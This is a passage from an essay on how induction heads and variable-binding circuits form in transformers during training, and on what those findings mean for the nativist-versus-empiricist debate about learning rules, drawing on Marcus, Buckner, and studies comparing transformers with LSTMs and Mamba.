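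The average loss can also hide changes. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested models on unfinished sentences that mention two people, one of them twice. For example, the right continuation of "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" is "Mary". Early in training, a model with 160 million parameters preferred the right name only 32% of the time, worse than guessing, while its loss on ordinary text kept falling. Heads that copied the repeated name were already active, but the head that later suppresses it had barely developed. When the researchers removed the copying heads' response to the particular sentence, the model's preference shifted towards the right name.

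Chen and colleagues found evidence that gradual progress underlies the phase change. Although the induction heads' scores jumped, the samples that contributed most to the heads were spread evenly through training. Samples from before or after the jump could replace those the model normally saw during it, and scores still rose when training skipped 95% of the samples in that window. They conclude that the signal accumulates steadily until the circuit forms, and that no special batch of text triggers it.

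At least one property of the weights themselves can change about as abruptly as the behaviour. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracked previous-token heads in two models, using a property of their weights that reflects how they use position. Halfway through formation, these heads ranked near the bottom of their models on this property. By the 1,000th training step they ranked in the top tenth, and they had begun attending to the previous token over the same period. The measure therefore did not identify the future previous-token heads in advance, though other properties of the weights might have changed earlier.

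The circuit also keeps changing after it has formed. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked three models with about a billion active parameters each. Their induction heads appeared within roughly the first 2% of training, but of all the heads in the early or final circuit, only about a third were in both. Some early induction heads began attending mostly to the first token of the text and stopped contributing to copying. Others began attending to earlier copies of the current token but remained necessary for copying.

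## Was the rule learned or built in?

Induction heads form in training without anyone designing them, so they look like evidence in the old dispute between nativists, who think much of the mind's structure is innate, and empiricists, who think most of it comes from experience. Nativists about rules claim that a learner must be able to represent variables and operate on them before it can learn any rule over variables.

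### The nativist claim

In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) proposed that before any experience of the world, a child has a way to represent variables, a set of operations on them and a way to combine those operations. He compared this to a microprocessor, which has registers and basic instructions before anyone runs a program on it. In his view, the child still has to learn particular rules, and does so by choosing how to combine the basic operations.

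"Innate" has had more than two dozen meanings. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, uses it to mean "acquired independently of learning". A nativist who uses the word this way could make any of three claims about rules.

| Claim | What the learner has before learning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Innate rule | A particular rule | A honey bee's method for working out where the sun is |
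| Innate machinery for rules | Variables, and operations that work on any value | A microprocessor's registers and instructions |
| Innate bias | A structure that makes some rules easier to learn | An image network that uses the same weights across the whole picture |

Bees that have seen the sun only in the afternoon can still estimate where it is in the morning. Marcus thinks they use an innate rule and learn only its numbers from experience. The rule takes the sun's last known position and adds the time since then multiplied by an estimate of its speed. His claim about human symbol use is second in the table.

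### The argument from induction heads

An empiricist could argue from the induction circuit as follows:

1. A transformer starts with random weights.
2. Training rewards it only for predicting the next token.
3. After training, it can copy arbitrary tokens.
4. So a system can learn a rule for arbitrary tokens without having the rule beforehand.

The first premise is true, but transformers can do a surprising amount with mostly random weights. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embedding layers and left the other weights at their random starting values. The models still learned in-context associative recall, which is close to the induction task, as well as decimal addition and balancing parentheses. Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present before training, if the inputs have the right structure.

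The result undermines the idea that a network with random weights has no useful structure, but it doesn't show that an untrained transformer can copy. Training still had to find a code for each token that the random layers happened to process in a useful way, and copying might fail for a token without such a code.

The second premise is better supported, because a language model has no teacher like the one in Seidenberg and Elman's network. The HAPAX models' poor copying showed that the reward for prediction also matters a great deal.

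The third premise needs a qualification because models often fail to copy undertrained tokens. The argument still supports a rule that covers nearly all the tokens a model has learned, and therefore far more token pairs than appeared in its training data.

Whether the conclusion counts against nativism depends on what "beforehand" includes. Marcus writes the possible sources of an ability as a formula:

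- cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A transformer starts with almost no innate knowledge, since random weights contain no facts about words or texts. But its innate algorithms include attention and the training method, and its innate formats include a separate vector for every position. The induction circuit shows that a system can acquire a copying rule with almost no innate knowledge, but it leaves open how much the innate algorithms and formats contribute.

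### How much attention supplies

Marcus's reviews of earlier networks suggest a strong objection, which is that the rule may be built in rather than learned. Within a year of the experiments on infants and made-up syllables, researchers had proposed at least nine models of the results. Marcus found that the successful ones all included some operation over variables, whether or not their designers described it that way. Gasser and Colunga's model, for example, had units that measured how similar two words in a sentence were. Marcus compared these units to a microprocessor instruction because the designers had defined the units' behavior for every possible input. Westermann's model of the English past tense had connections that could copy any verb stem before training began.

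An attention head has a similar mechanism, since it measures how well a query matches the key at each position it can attend to. It also uses the same matrices at every position, so what it learns from comparing two positions can help it compare any others. A network with separate connections for each position would have to learn every comparison separately, and a 1,000-token prompt has 499,500 pairs of positions. Both occurrences of "blick" also start with the same vector, which the residual stream carries to later layers.

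The model then has little left to learn to acquire a copying rule. Suppose a head's query-key and output-value matrices both equal the identity matrix. The head compares the current vector with earlier ones and copies the one that matches best, even if the vectors are random and it has never processed them before. Induction only requires shifting the comparison by one position, which the previous-token head does. On this view, the designers built in operations over variables when they chose attention, and training merely connected them.

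Engineers kept attention because it worked, but calling that selection a kind of learning doesn't help here. Marcus rejects the same argument about evolution. He argues that if every change over time counts as learning, so does the formation of rocks, and the word no longer distinguishes learned from built-in.

### Why a capacity to compare is not yet a rule

The objection is right that the equipment for comparing tokens is built in, but an attention head's learned matrices determine what it compares. The head doesn't start out testing whether two tokens are the same, and one of the same design can instead learn to look back from "in" for "keep" and predict "mind". Gasser and Colunga's units, by contrast, measured similarity from the start, and experience couldn't change that.

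The transformer architecture makes the copying rule possible and fairly easy to learn, but training determines whether a model learns it. Ordinary one-layer transformers don't form induction heads, even though they have attention. Models with enough layers form them only if the training text repeats itself in ways that make copying useful.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the copying rule itself must be innate, but a weaker one to Marcus, who thinks the machinery is innate and the rules are learned. A transformer fits that description fairly well, so the remaining dispute is about what kind of machinery a learner needs.

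The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends a moderate empiricism that allows for a good deal of innate structure in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023). He argues that the important distinction is between domain-specific and domain-general structure. An innate module that responds only to flies and controls only darting movements of the tongue is highly domain-specific, while an innate memory that can store any experience is domain-general. Moderate empiricists accept innate domain-general structure but try to do without innate domain-specific structure and innate concepts.

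Attention belongs in the same category as the memory. Buckner includes it in a list of domain-general biases taken from the computer scientists Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio. They attribute to attention the bias that shuffling its inputs only shuffles its outputs, which is not specific to words or copying.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accused the empiricist David Hume of "cheating" because he relied on an innate faculty of imagination. Buckner replies that Hume ruled out innate ideas but not innate faculties. An empiricist could defend the use of attention in the same way.

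But operations over variables are domain-general too, since the rule f(x) = x works for any x. Buckner himself places Marcus among the nativists whose proposals are more domain-general. If only domain-specific structure counts as nativism, then Marcus's proposal about variables is hardly nativist, and induction heads can't refute it.

Nativists and empiricists still differ over how to build the structure in. According to Buckner, nativists prefer to write it in explicit symbols that apply to a particular domain, while empiricists prefer to build it into the general layout of a network. Attention is an example of the empiricist approach. Induction heads are therefore evidence that a learner can acquire a copying rule without a ready-made test for sameness or explicit symbols for variables, but not that it could do so without any suitable structure.

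### Copying without attention

If attention supplies much of the rule, copying should be harder for models without it. Jelassi and colleagues compared transformers with an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, and Mamba, a newer design called a state-space model. Both process text one token at a time and summarise it in a fixed-size memory.

A fixed memory limits how many strings a model can copy. Each state of the memory leads to one output, so the model can't correctly copy more strings than it has states. For random strings of L symbols from an alphabet of D, Jelassi and colleagues proved that:

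- error rate > 1 − (number of possible states) / D^L

A model needs about 1,410 bits of memory to store any string of 300 letters. A memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits, so lack of space needn't prevent copying at this length. A model could still fail to learn how to use the space.

In the experiments, the transformers and Mamba each had about 160 million parameters, and the LSTM had about 40 million because larger LSTMs were hard to train. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers learned to copy from about one hundredth as many examples as Mamba did. The LSTM never learned to copy strings of 300 letters, though it could learn to copy shorter ones.

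Jelassi and colleagues then trained all the models on strings of up to 50 tokens until they copied them perfectly, and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than those in training, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually.

All the models had the same task and the same kind of data, so the architecture must account for much of the difference. This supports the objection that attention supplies a good part of the rule. But Mamba and the LSTM learned to copy short strings perfectly, so a model can learn some form of copying without comparing positions directly. The copying they learned seems to have depended on the length of the string.

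The comparison shows which models can extend copying to longer strings. Every letter in the tests had also appeared in training, so the comparison doesn't show which models can extend copying to unfamiliar symbols, the question Marcus cares about most.

The difference also appears in models trained on ordinary text. Pythia transformers were better than Mamba models of similar size at looking up a number in a phone book given in the prompt, even though the Mamba models were better at predicting text from a standard collection.

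### Learning to follow a chain of variables

Copying with an induction head takes one comparison, but the programs in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* require up to four. The paper's transformer, with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, started with random weights and trained only on these programs, so it couldn't have learned about variables from English text or ordinary computer code.

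Its accuracy rose in two jumps, which separate three phases of training.

| Phase | Accuracy | How the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| First 800 steps | About 12% | With a digit, but hardly better than chance |
| From about step 1,200 to step 14,000 | About 56% | Mostly with the number on the first or second line |
| By the end of training, at step 105,400 | Over 99.9% | By following the chain of assignments |

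The shortcut in the second phase worked because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. When the answer was on the first line, the model was right more than 90% of the time. Training with five other sets of random starting weights led to the same three phases.

To find out how the final model worked, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain, such as the 8 in "b = 8". They then copied the model's activity on the changed program into its run on the original, one position and layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to the new number. The positions that changed the answer followed the chain from "b = 8" to a later line such as "q = b", and so on to the end of the program. The model developed this route first for one-step programs and later for longer chains.

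Two further tests make it unlikely that the model had memorised a table. In one, the researchers trained a new model on programs that left out 10% of the combinations of variable and number, and it handled those combinations about as well as the rest. In the other, they gave the original model chains of up to 13 steps. It remained highly accurate as long as the answer wasn't on the first two lines, where its old shortcuts could interfere.

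The researchers describe this as variable binding "without explicit architectural support". Marcus could reply that the architecture provides support in another form, since each position has its own memory that attention can read. But the same architecture didn't always learn to follow chains, which means attention didn't guarantee that models would learn the general method. In early experiments with simpler programs, models could solve the task with shortcuts, so the researchers added more and longer irrelevant chains.

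### Combining retrieval with arithmetic

Marcus's proposal also includes a way to combine operations. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied how a transformer learns to do this. They gave it assignments such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42" and then a sum such as "b + 19". Addition was modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gave 11. The model had two layers with one attention head each, and only the second layer had a feedforward part.

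The first head acts much like a previous-token head and records at "17" that the variable before it was b. The second head matches this record with the b in the sum. It then passes 17 to the feedforward part, which adds it to 19, whereas an induction head would raise the logit for 17. The feedforward part does the same addition whether a number comes from a variable or appears directly in the sum. When the researchers tested the adding circuit on its own, it added 99.94% of all pairs of numbers correctly.

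Exoo and colleagues left about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers out of training, in every form. For example, if they left out 1 + 3, they also left out "c + 3" whenever c was 1. They also kept some variables out of the first position in a sum and others out of the second. The trained model was right 99.4% of the time on the missing pairs of numbers and 99.6% of the time on variables in new positions.

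The model learned to add plain numbers first. It got much better at matching variables around step 5,300, but still failed completely when one particular variable appeared in a position it had never occupied during training. The model overcame this only between steps 14,500 and 16,000. In a second training run, a different variable lagged behind. Attention was equally available for all the variables from the start, so the uneven progress must have come from what the model had learned so far.

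The model also needed suitable training data. It learned to add all pairs of plain numbers only when training included about a quarter of them, and it needed roughly one sum with two variables for every five sums without variables.

Exoo and colleagues also worked out mathematically how training produces the match. They assumed that the first head and the addition already work, and calculated the first change that training makes to the second head's query-key matrix. If u(v) is the code that the first head writes for variable v, the main part of this change, leaving out a term for position, is proportional to:

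- sum over all variables v of u(v) u(v)ᵀ

Each variable in the training data adds a term that matches its code with itself. A new variable's match score depends on how much its code overlaps with theirs. In the simplified model the codes are orthogonal, so the head would have learned a list of 12 matches, and a thirteenth variable would have a match score of 0.

With many overlapping codes, the same sum acts more like a rule. Suppose there are 50,000 tokens whose codes are random vectors of length 1 in 64 dimensions. A token in the sum scores about 782 with itself, and a new token scores about 781. Real codes aren't random, but the example shows how training on individual tokens can produce a match that also works for new ones.

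### What this means for infants

Marcus doesn't treat his experiments with infants as proof that rules or their machinery are innate, because an ability that appears early might still be learned. Newborns recognise their mother's language within a few days, although nobody thinks they are born knowing which language she speaks. Early abilities only limit how much time and experience the learning could have taken. That limit may be very tight, because newborns detected repeated syllables in speech in a 2012 study by Gervain, Berent and Werker that Marcus cites.

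His main argument for nativism was that the best-known networks of the time couldn't learn general rules from limited examples, and he showed why. Transformers weaken this argument because they can learn at least a copying rule. But they weaken it only for learners that have something like attention, and the argument still applies to the networks he tested.

Infants may or may not learn in a similar way. Buckner thinks networks can at least show what a learner can extract from certain kinds of data without innate domain-specific knowledge. To explain how people learn, a network must also share the relevant structure with the human brain, and the existence of induction heads in transformers isn't evidence that it does.

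Transformers and infants also learn from different data. A transformer receives text already divided into tokens, and every "ga" starts with the same vector, whereas an infant has to recognise two slightly different sounds as the same syllable. Language models typically need many millions of words to form induction heads, probably more than a seven-month-old has heard.

The two minutes of syllables in Marcus's experiment are more like a prompt than training. A transformer can continue a new pattern in its prompt because of what it learned in training. An infant's ability to do something similar might come from months of listening, from evolution, or from both.

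Even if infants could learn the machinery for rules, they might still be born with it. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which could die if it had to learn to climb by trial and error. An innate ability can be useful just because it is available early. The circuits that Fittschen and colleagues transplanted were useful to language models for the same reason.
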